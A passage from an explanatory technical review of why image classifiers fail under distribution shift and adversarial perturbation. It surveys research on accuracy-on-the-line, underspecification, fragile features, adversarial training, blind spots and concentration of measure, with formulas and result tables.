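| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |

The line held across changes in model size, length of training and amount of training data. A developer choosing between two models for one of these new settings can therefore usually pick the one that scores higher on the usual test, though its accuracy will generally be lower in the new setting than on that test.

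Recht and colleagues had already suggested how such a line could arise. Suppose each model j has a skill s_j, each image has a difficulty τ, and the model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s_j − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy is

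Φ((s_j − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

Miller and colleagues transformed accuracy with the inverse of Φ, which makes it a linear function of the skill s_j. On a second test set, μ and σ differ but the models' skills are the same, so plotting the transformed accuracies on the two sets against each other gives a straight line. Harder images shift the line downwards without changing the order of the models.

The explanation depends on one underlying skill being enough to describe how well a model does on both test sets. It would fail if models gained accuracy on the first set by using clues that are absent or misleading in the second.

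### Where the relation fails

Miller and colleagues reported exceptions themselves. One was a set of tissue images used to test whether models could detect breast cancer that had spread. Models that were 95% accurate on images from the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% at a new hospital, where staff had stained and photographed the slides differently. For CIFAR-10 images with random noise added independently to each pixel value, R² was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise was correlated between pixels in the same way as the photographs.

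In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found real datasets on which models with higher accuracy on the usual test did worse on different data. They argue that earlier studies could miss this because choosing which models to keep by their results on the usual test can discard the models that do best on other data.

Wrong labels in the training data are one possible reason that accuracy can rise on one test and fall on another. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), models learned to classify coloured digits, and colour was a less reliable clue in the second test than in the first. Accuracy on the two tests rose together when few training labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were. In a further comparison, the two still rose together when training stopped before the model had fitted every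 wrong label.

A positive correlation across all inputs can also hide a negative one across many of them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across all the images from the fifth collection, the correlation between accuracy on the original four collections and accuracy on the fifth was 0.86. They then used an optimisation program to search for images on which the correlation was as negative as possible. On a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, it was −0.60.

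MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* illustrates how a model could do well at one hospital and worse at another. If the first hospital's X-rays carry an irrelevant marking that often appears with a disease, the model can raise its score there by relying on the marking. It may then miss the disease at a hospital that doesn't use the marking.

Because the program searched for a negative correlation, it might have found one by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the images with one group of models and measuring the correlation with another. Random subsets of images gave a strong positive correlation, and the most often misclassified images gave a weak one, so difficulty alone did not cause the negative correlation. The size of the effect also varied widely. In a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and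 sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the images.

Checking with new models does not show that new images of the same kind would give the same results. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) describe a related problem in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. If a model correctly classifies 90% of pictures of zebras with people, a program that returns only the other 10% can make the model seem to fail on all such pictures. A subset is more useful if someone can say what its members have in common. Salaudeen and colleagues partly did this, finding that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with conditions of the lining around the lungs or an enlarged central chest area.

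Both results can be true, because Miller and colleagues measured average accuracy over a whole collection and Salaudeen and colleagues looked at parts of it. The model with the higher usual score is likely to be the better choice for a hospital whose patients resemble the whole collection, but it may well be the worse one for a hospital whose patients mostly resemble the 55,000.

The evidence for how often the relation holds outside research also depends on which datasets researchers have tried. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* examined the leading datasets and concluded that most do not contain the kind of change that would penalise a model for relying on misleading clues. It recommends looking for data from before and after an event, such as a pandemic, that disrupted those clues.

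## Why training for accuracy leaves errors where data are thin

Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters to make a number called the loss as small as possible. For a single example, the usual loss is −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It is near zero when the model is confident and right, and about 5 when the model gives the correct label a probability of only 0.7%. The training program minimises the average over all n training examples:

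(1/n) Σ L(f(x_i), y_i).

Suppose a region of inputs has a probability of one in 100,000 and the training set has 50,000 examples, as in CIFAR-10. There is a 61% chance that none of the examples comes from the region, in which case the model's outputs there don't affect the average training loss. Even with unlimited data, a loss of 5 throughout the region would add only 0.00005 to the average.

A model still gives an answer for inputs in regions where training data are thin, and it can assign high probability to a class that a person wouldn't see. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network gave one class, such as "cat", a probability above 90%. The resulting pictures still look like noise to a person. One ordinary network they studied this way classifies 94.78%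 of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly.

### Equally accurate models that differ elsewhere

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. They compare this to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions. If the models behave differently on other kinds of input, the developer gets one of them more or less arbitrarily.

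To test this, they trained the network ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times. They changed only the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the network's starting parameters. They then tested all 50 networks on ordinary photographs and on the most severely altered photographs in ImageNet-C.

| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across networks |
|---|---|---|
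| Unaltered | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |

If each network's errors on the 50,000 pixelated photographs had been independent, the standard deviation of accuracy across networks would have been about 0.2 percentage points. It was more than ten times that, so some random seeds produced networks that were consistently better at classifying pixelated photographs. Accuracy on unaltered photographs gave little indication of which networks these were.

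This is compatible with the straight lines Miller and colleagues found, because their models ranged from poor to excellent on the usual test. The 50 networks here had almost the same score, so we can't use it to tell them apart.

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger network first trained on 300 million images. Its average accuracy on pixelated photographs was much higher, at 55.5%, but the standard deviation was still 0.8 points, compared with 0.1 points on unaltered photographs.

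They also trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, again changing only random starting values. The versions differed more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Only 287 photographs came from that type of camera, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the larger differences (p = 0.007).

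Biased data collection tends to push every model trained on the data towards the same mistake. Underspecification makes the mistakes vary between training runs, so some runs may produce models that behave well. To find them, a developer has to test the behaviour in question, for example by running the models on photographs from a new camera.

### Fragile features that predict the label

Some errors have a different explanation, in which the model has learned something true about the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any number f(x) computed from an input. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and features scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if

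E[y f(x)] > 0,

meaning that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst allowed perturbation δ of each input:

E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] > 0.

Some features are predictive but fragile, meaning that a small change to the input can make them indicate the wrong label. In the tiny pictures that Fawzi and colleagues studied, overall brightness predicts the label perfectly, but a barely visible darkening reverses the prediction. Ordinary training favours whatever lowers the average loss, so it does not distinguish fragile features from robust ones.

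To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered and relabeled the CIFAR-10 training pictures. For each picture, they chose a class at random, changed the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and used that class as the label. Most of the labels would look wrong to a person, since a picture labeled "cat" might still look like a dog. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal ones. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

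In a harder version, each class had one fixed replacement label, so all the dogs might be labeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible shapes would then call every normal dog a cat. But the second network classified 43.7% of normal test pictures correctly, so the slight alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of the new class. If the alterations had only exploited accidents in how the first network behaved away from its data, the second network would have learned nothing useful from them.

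If a model makes errors in some region because it has seen too few examples from there, enough further examples from that region should correct them. More ordinary pictures are unlikely to help when the errors come from relying on a fragile feature, because the feature will work on most of those pictures too.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that fragile features are not the only cause. They cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not use such features and so cannot teach a new network anything about normal pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of model weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful fragile features are, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations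 of images from them alone. The 43.7% result is still hard to explain without fragile features, but it does not show what share of adversarial examples depends on them.

### Training on the worst nearby input

Adversarial training changes what the training program minimises. Instead of the loss on each training input, it uses the highest loss anywhere within a distance ε of that input:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i),

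where θ stands for the model's parameters. A feature that an allowed perturbation can reverse no longer helps to lower this loss. Since fragile features carry real information about the label, giving them up can reduce ordinary accuracy.

Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so the program approximates it. For a CIFAR-10 picture, it typically works out whether increasing or decreasing each pixel value would raise the loss, then moves every value by 2/255 in that direction. If a value has moved more than 8/255 from the original, the program pulls it back to that limit. After ten such steps, it adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered picture. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that each training step takes nine times as much computation as in ordinary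 training.

Salvatore and colleagues describe an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy whose robust accuracy is 0% for changes of up to 8/255, while adversarially trained networks now exceed 70% robust accuracy. But adversarial training covers only inputs near the training inputs, and a new input may be far from all of them.

### Blind spots between the training inputs

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, measured how far each test picture was from the training data. They averaged its distance to the five nearest training pictures, using a network's internal values because pixel distances are a poor guide to similarity. On all three datasets they tested, attacks on adversarially trained networks tended to succeed more often on pictures further from the training data.

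This correlation does not prove that distance is the cause, since unusual pictures may be harder to classify for other reasons. In a second experiment, Zhang, Chen and colleagues changed the pictures directly. They took MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, mostly white on black, and replaced each pixel value x with αx + β, which alters contrast and brightness. With suitable values of α and β, the strokes stay white and the black background becomes dark grey. The table gives the brightness of the background on a scale from 0% (black) to 100% (white). Because the strokes and background now contrasted less, they also reduced the size of the perturbations allowed.

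| Background | Largest change allowed to a pixel | Accuracy before attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.30 | 98.2% | 9.7% |
| 10% grey | 0.27 | 98.5% | 82.5% |
| 20% grey | 0.24 | 98.5% | 95.5% |
| 30% grey | 0.21 | 98.1% | 99.95% |

The network classified the digits on grey as accurately as the originals, but it lost nearly all of its robustness. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, a 10% grey background left accuracy at about 86% but raised the success rate of attacks from 6.4% to 56%. Networks trained by methods that can prove robustness around the training inputs had the same weakness.

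Zhang, Chen and colleagues call such pictures blind spots, meaning valid inputs in regions where the training data are sparse. Their distance measurements do not fully support this description. When they reduced the contrast of the test pictures, the attacks became far more successful, but the distances to the training data hardly changed. Either the measure does not capture the kind of distance that matters, or something besides sparse data also contributes.

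### How many examples robustness needs

Adversarial training might also fall short because robustness takes more data than accuracy does. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a simple Gaussian model. Each input is a list of d measurements, with average θ in one class and −θ in the other. The entries of θ are typically about 1 in size. Each measurement also contains independent random noise with standard deviation σ, which can be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4).

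In this model, one labelled example is enough to train a classifier that, with high probability, has an error rate of at most 1%. If the example is x with label y, the classifier uses w = yx as its weights and puts a new input x′ in class +1 when the weighted sum w·x′ is positive.

If an attacker can change every measurement by up to ε, where ε is at most 1/4, averaging yx over a number of examples proportional to ε²√d gives a robust classifier. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, no training method can get a robust error much below 50%, which is the error of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

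An example with 10,000 measurements shows where the difference comes from. Let each entry of θ be +1 or −1, let the noise have a standard deviation of 5, and let ε be 0.25, a twentieth of that standard deviation.

| Training examples | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | about 50% |
| 10 | practically 100% | practically 100% |

With one training example, each weight is the correct value of +1 or −1 plus noise of about 5. On a random new input from class +1, the noise in the 10,000 weights mostly cancels out. The weighted sum averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so it is almost always positive. An attacker who knows the weights can shift each measurement by 0.25 in whichever direction lowers the sum, so the noise no longer cancels. Together, these shifts lower the sum by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' sizes, or about 10,200, which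 is more than the average of 10,000. Averaging ten training examples reduces the noise in each weight to about 1.6 and the attacker's effect to about 3,800.

As the number of input values, d, grows, the classifier can still learn to be accurate from a single example even if the noise grows like d^(1/4). The number of examples needed to average out that noise grows with the square of the noise, or like √d. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and a 224-by-224-pixel colour picture has 150,528, 49 times as many. In the Gaussian model, that increase would multiply the data needed for robustness by about seven, while accuracy would still need only one example.

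The gap between the data needed for accuracy and for robustness depends on the kind of data, and photographs are not Gaussian. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which every measurement is exactly +1 or −1. Rounding each measurement to the nearer of the two values undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is then enough for robustness as well. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, and adding a similar step to a network greatly reduced the data it needed to become robust on MNIST, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Such rounding may partly explain the blind spots on MNIST, because a grey background is closer than a black one to any fixed cut-off between black and white, so a smaller change can push it across.

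Schmidt and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network could fit the CIFAR-10 training pictures even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test pictures was 47%, about 50 points lower than on the training pictures. Its ordinary test accuracy was about 87%, so the drop on new pictures was mostly in robustness.

### Whether more data and larger models have closed the gap

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen substantially since then, partly because researchers now train on synthetic images. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, measures it with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the result is an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might find errors that AutoAttack misses.

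*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares networks adversarially trained with different numbers of synthetic images.

| Synthetic pictures | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| 1 million | 91.4% | 64.0% |
| 20 million | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The networks also differ in size and length of training, so the extra pictures may not explain all of the improvement. Still, we would expect this trend if robustness needs more data than accuracy. The method needs no additional real photographs to train the program that generates the pictures.

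Huang, Chen and Lin raised the scores further by training the classifier to make its internal representations of pictures similar to the generator's. Attackers can exploit small variations in a network's internal values, so *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) blocked these variations in networks that had already been through adversarial training. The table gives each method's best robust accuracy for changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), and up to 4/255 on ImageNet.

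| Dataset | Generator's representations: ordinary accuracy | Generator's representations: robust accuracy | MeanSparse: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 72.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.0% | 37.4% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.3% | 56.4% | 62.1% |

A smaller difference between training and test results does not by itself make a model robust. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports cutting the "robust generalization gap" on CIFAR-100 from 14.32% to 2.51%, but robust accuracy rose only from 30.98% to 36.20%. If the gap is the usual difference between robust accuracy on training and test data, the improved model must also fail under attack on most of its training pictures. More pictures of the same kind would then help little unless the model could also fit them better.

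For vision models trained on very large collections, increasing model size seems to improve robustness more than adding data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in data reduced the success rate of attacks by about 3.2%, while a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by about 13.4%. These tests did not search for the worst change to each picture, so they provide little evidence about robust accuracy in the strict sense.

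Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far adversarial training could go on CIFAR-10. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a formula for the loss:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants, two of which they adjusted for the quality of the pictures. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E remains. Their best network reached a robust accuracy of 73.71%, and the formula predicts that further growth would level off near 90%. Getting to the human level, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

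Part of the shortfall comes from the test, which keeps a picture's original label even after the picture has been altered. AutoAttack produced 2,629 pictures that the research team's best network got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify them and judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original class, including some that clearly showed a different one. It is a mistake to mark the network wrong on these, just as it would be to require the answer 3 for a 3 that had been retouched into an 8.

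Without those 727 pictures, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5%, compared with an estimated 96.5% for people. The human estimate is based on the assumption that people would correctly classify every altered picture that the network got right. The pictures were designed to fool the network, and nobody searched for changes that would fool people.

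## How errors can be rare yet close to almost every input

The stripe model's errors are rare but close to every input by design. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a trained network's errors, which nobody places deliberately, are also close to most inputs.

### The first searches

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such errors by adjusting the input instead of the network. They took a picture x that a network f classified correctly, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

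minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

Solving this exactly is too hard for a large network, so their program minimised c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l). The first term keeps the change small, and the second is low when the network favours the wrong label, l. The program tried different values of the constant c to find a small change that still produced that label.

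One network that Szegedy and colleagues trained had two layers of 100 units and classified MNIST digits. It made no errors on the training pictures and got 1.64% of the test pictures wrong. The table shows the results of altering the training pictures. The size of a change is the square root of the average squared change in pixel value.

| Change to the pictures | Size per pixel | Pictures misclassified |
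|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Found by search | 0.058 | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 0% |
| Random noise | 0.3 | 5% |

Even smaller changes caused errors in larger networks. For AlexNet, the average change over 64 photographs was 0.0065. In one published set of different photographs, it labelled every one "ostrich" after changes that are hard to see.

To explain how a network could generalise well and still have errors next to nearly every picture, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the errors might be like the rational numbers. A real number drawn at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being a fraction of two whole numbers, but some of these fractions are as close to it as you like. Similarly, errors might be so improbable that a test almost never includes one, yet so densely scattered that nearly every test picture has one nearby. They added that they did not deeply understand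 how often such errors appear.

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) turned the analogy into a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative, and is right about every irrational number and wrong about every rational one. Random testing would never expose the errors. They objected that nothing in a network's training would produce such a strange rule, so the analogy describes the puzzle without giving a mechanism.

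Two networks trained on different pictures can share many errors, which would be unlikely if each had its own scattered, accidental pockets of error. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training pictures into two halves and trained a network on each. They altered test pictures to fool the first network, then enlarged the changes to a size of 0.1 per pixel. The second network misclassified 43% of these pictures, compared with 2.7% of pictures altered by random noise of the same size.

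### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every value by ε, always in the direction that raises the sum, then

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η, where η = ε sign(w) and w·η = εmn.

In this formula, n is the number of input values and m is the average size of a weight. The change to each value stays at ε as n grows, but the change to the sum grows in proportion to n. With enough input values, changes too small to notice can add up to a large effect. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. When they changed each pixel by 0.25 in this way, the error rate rose to 99%.

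Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the popular designs behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. If so, an attacker doesn't need a long search. It is enough to calculate the slope of the loss J at the original picture and take a single step:

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ).

This is the fast gradient sign method. With ε = 0.25, it made one kind of network misclassify 89.4% of the MNIST test pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The linear explanation can also account for errors shared between networks. Networks that learn the same task from similar data may end up with similar slopes, in which case one change will cause errors in all of them.

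Tanay and Griffin objected that the sum w·x also grows with n, so the attacker's effect need not grow relative to that sum. To check, they enlarged the pictures of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which gives 51 times as many input values. At both sizes, a linear classifier had an error rate of 2.7%, and an attacker had to change each pixel by about 0.16 to get 99% of the pictures misclassified.

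They also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every picture is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the noise, so its answer changes only if the right half switches between black and white, which also changes the correct answer. Linear behaviour is therefore not enough to cause adversarial examples. On the digits, moreover, the changes that fool a linear classifier are easy to see and look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas those that fool deep networks look like faint static.

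*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation's assumption that a picture and its altered copy lie in the same linear piece of the function a network computes. Many networks compute functions made up of such pieces, which can be counted along a straight path between the two pictures. The two pictures lay in different pieces, and paths in the direction of the fast gradient sign method crossed significantly more pieces than paths in random directions. This rules out the strict version of the explanation. The loss could still rise fairly steadily across many pieces, and it probably does, because otherwise a single step along the slope would be unlikely to work so often.

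### A boundary tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin proposed a different mechanism, in which the classifier's decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes, lies close to the data because it is tilted. As an analogy, the training data can be represented by dots on a tabletop, red on the left and blue on the right, and the boundary by a large sheet of glass that stands upright on the line between them and extends below the table. If the glass leans left until it is nearly flat, it still meets the table along the same line, so every dot stays on its own side. But the glass is now just above the red dots and just below the blue ones, so a red dot that rises slightly off the table will cross it.

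The trick works because the dots do not vary in height. Real pictures vary at least a little in every direction, so tilting the boundary changes some answers, but perhaps very few. For normally distributed data with variance v across the upright boundary and a much smaller variance v_z in the direction of the tilt, the share of inputs whose label changes is

(1/π) [arctan(√(v_z/v) tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v_z/v) tan θ₁)],

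where θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles from upright before and after. If v_z is a millionth of v, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of inputs. It also brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical input, and a random test would barely register the difference.

Overfitting can cause such a tilt. Minor variations in the data may happen to separate a few more training examples, and a classifier that uses them tilts its boundary in that direction. Tanay and Griffin found that linear classifiers tilted strongly when trained with too little regularisation (a penalty on large weights), and that a suitable penalty prevented the strongest adversarial examples. Similarly, when Szegedy and colleagues raised the penalty on a linear digit classifier from 0.0001 to 1, the average change needed to fool it rose from 0.062 to 0.14 per pixel, but its test error also rose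 from 7.4% to 20%.

The tilted boundary explains how high accuracy and nearby errors can coexist without any strange pockets of error. But the mathematics covers only linear classifiers. Deep networks have boundaries that curve in complicated ways, so for them the explanation is closer to an analogy.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

All these explanations treat the location of the errors as a fault of the model. Gilmer and colleagues used their two spheres to examine whether a model with the same error rate could have its errors farther from most inputs.

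The inner sphere has radius 1 and the outer one radius 1.3, so a surface halfway between them would separate the classes perfectly. The network that passed 20 million random tests was trained on 50 million random points. The search then found errors that were on average 0.18 away. It moved each point back onto its own sphere after every step, so every error was a valid input with an undisputed label. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same procedure found no errors.

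Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of the inner sphere. Its errors are farthest, on average, from the other points on the sphere if they form one round cap, like the ice around the North Pole. This follows from a theorem of Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman, which covers sets of any given probability. A model with its errors in such a cap is the equivalent of the corner model.

On an ordinary globe, a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface reaches down to about 78° north, far from most of the world. In 500 dimensions, it reaches down to 6° north. On a sphere of radius 1, the squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/500 and a typical coordinate is about 1/√500, or 0.045, in size. One of these coordinates is the point's height above the equator, so nearly all points are within about 0.1 of the equator, and the cap must reach down to a height of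 about 0.1 to cover 1% of them.

The height of a random point is close to normally distributed with standard deviation 1/√n. The edge of a cap with probability μ is therefore at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution function. A typical point is near height zero, so this is also roughly its distance from the cap. Gilmer and colleagues proved that for any model that is right on at least half of the inner sphere,

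average distance to the nearest error ≤ O(Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n),

where the O allows for a constant factor. In their simulations of actual caps, the expression without that factor matched the average distance closely. For μ = 1% and n = 500 it is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart.

| Error rate | Largest average distance, 500 dimensions | Largest average distance, 3,072 dimensions |
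|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.104 | 0.042 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.138 | 0.056 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.213 | 0.086 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.233 | 0.094 |

Making errors 100,000 times rarer little more than doubles the distance. These figures also make the trained network's 0.18 less surprising. Nobody knows its true error rate, but if it were one in ten million, even a perfect cap would be only 0.23 away. Gilmer and colleagues then trained 60 more networks of three designs on different amounts of data. Whenever they could measure both the error rate and the average distance, the distance was close to the largest possible for that error rate. On this task, the distances were short because the networks had errors at all, not because those errors were badly arranged.

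One of the three designs was simple enough to show where the errors came from. After a rotation of the input, this "quadratic network" computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and answers "outer sphere" if the total is above 1. The squares add up to 1 on the inner sphere and to 1.69 on the outer one, so the network is perfect exactly when every coefficient α is between 1/1.69, or 0.59, and 1. With an unlimited supply of training points, it learned such coefficients and had no errors at all. With a million training points, it again made no errors in 20 million random tests, but 394 of its 500 coefficients were outside the permitted range.

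Gilmer and colleagues estimated the error rate of this second version at about 10⁻¹¹. One passage in their main text instead gives 325 wrong coefficients and an error rate of 10⁻²⁰. The numbers used here come from a figure caption and match a later passage in the paper.

A random point spreads its length over all 500 directions, so the errors from coefficients that are too high or too low mostly cancel out, and the total is about right. But if α₁ is 1.5, the inner-sphere point with z₁ = 1 and zeros elsewhere gives a total of 1.5, and the network wrongly places it on the outer sphere. Random sampling will practically never produce such a point.

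In another run, the quadratic network started with perfect coefficients and then went through ordinary training. The average loss fell further, but after 1,000 steps the network was making errors. It had become more confident on typical points and less accurate on rare ones.

### From spheres to photographs

The sphere theorem is an example of concentration of measure. In a concentrated space, any set with a noticeable share of the probability is close to almost every point. If you expand the 1% cap in 500 dimensions by 0.2 in every direction, it covers about 98% of the sphere.

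In the general case, let h(α, ε) be the smallest probability that a set with probability at least α can have after it is expanded by ε. A model with error rate α must then have a risk of at least h(α, ε) at radius ε, because the expanded error set is exactly the set of inputs from which an attacker can reach an error. Finding h for a real distribution is difficult, since we can learn little about photographs from a theorem about spheres.

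Gilmer and colleagues doubted that their result for spheres would fully carry over to handwritten digits, because a sphere extends equally in all directions, while digits vary a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in others. They constructed a hypothetical error set for MNIST by cutting off the last 1% of digits along the direction of greatest variation. The digits were at an average Euclidean distance of 6.59 from this set, but only 1.3 from the errors of an ordinary trained network with an error rate of 0.7%. Errors about this rare can therefore be much further from the digits than the network's errors were.

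Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues developed a way to estimate h from samples in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019). When each pixel value can change by up to a set amount, their program covers the densest groups of training pictures with boxes and treats everything outside the boxes as an error. This puts the errors among unusual pictures, well away from the common ones. The table compares two such artificial error sets with two trained networks on CIFAR-10, for changes of up to 8/255.

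| Source of the errors | Ordinary error rate | Error rate under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial set, fewer errors | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| Artificial set, more errors | 14.2% | 29.2% |
| Leading robust network in 2018 | 12.7% | 53.0% |
| Leading robust network in 2026 | 6.4% | 24.7% |

Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration could not be the only reason for the 2018 network's weakness, because a model with slightly more errors on ordinary inputs could in principle have had far fewer under attack. The 2026 network, which has 75.28% robust accuracy, has confirmed this. Its error rate under attack is lower than the second artificial set's and within about seven percentage points of the first's.

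Neither artificial set gives a true limit, because the program may have missed a better one. There may also be no training method that can produce a model whose errors fall inside such a set. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3, the gap was already small in 2018: 10.7% for the network and 8.3% for an artificial set with a similar ordinary error rate.

### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

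Because of concentration, robustness depends on how many errors a model makes, which gives developers a reason to pursue higher accuracy. Others have argued that improving either accuracy or robustness can worsen the other.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a model's error rate under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of inputs the model gets wrong without an attack, and the boundary error is the share it gets right but an attacker can push across its decision boundary. The paper's training method, TRADES, has a setting that lets the developer choose how much natural error to accept in return for less boundary error.

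In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a distribution in which a trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable for every method. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong clue and d weak ones. The strong clue equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each weak clue is the label times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

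If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, a single weak clue predicts the label barely better than chance, but the average of all of them has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift each value by 0.06, or 2η, can move each weak clue's mean from +0.03 to −0.03. The weak clues then look just as they would for the opposite label. The strong clue hardly changes, since a shift of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

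Suppose a classifier has 99% ordinary accuracy. The strong clue is wrong in 5% of cases, and the classifier can be wrong in at most a fifth of those, since that would account for all of its 1% of errors. So when the clues conflict, it must follow the weak ones at least 80% of the time. An attacker can create the same conflict in the other 95% of cases by reversing the weak clues. The classifier will again follow them at least 80% of the time and be wrong, so its robust accuracy is at most 0.2 × 95%, or 19%.

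More generally, if the strong clue is right with probability p, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p), which is 19δ when p = 0.95.

| Ordinary accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

The last row describes a classifier that uses only the strong clue. Unlimited training data would not change any of these figures, so this obstacle differs from the shortage of examples that Schmidt and colleagues studied.

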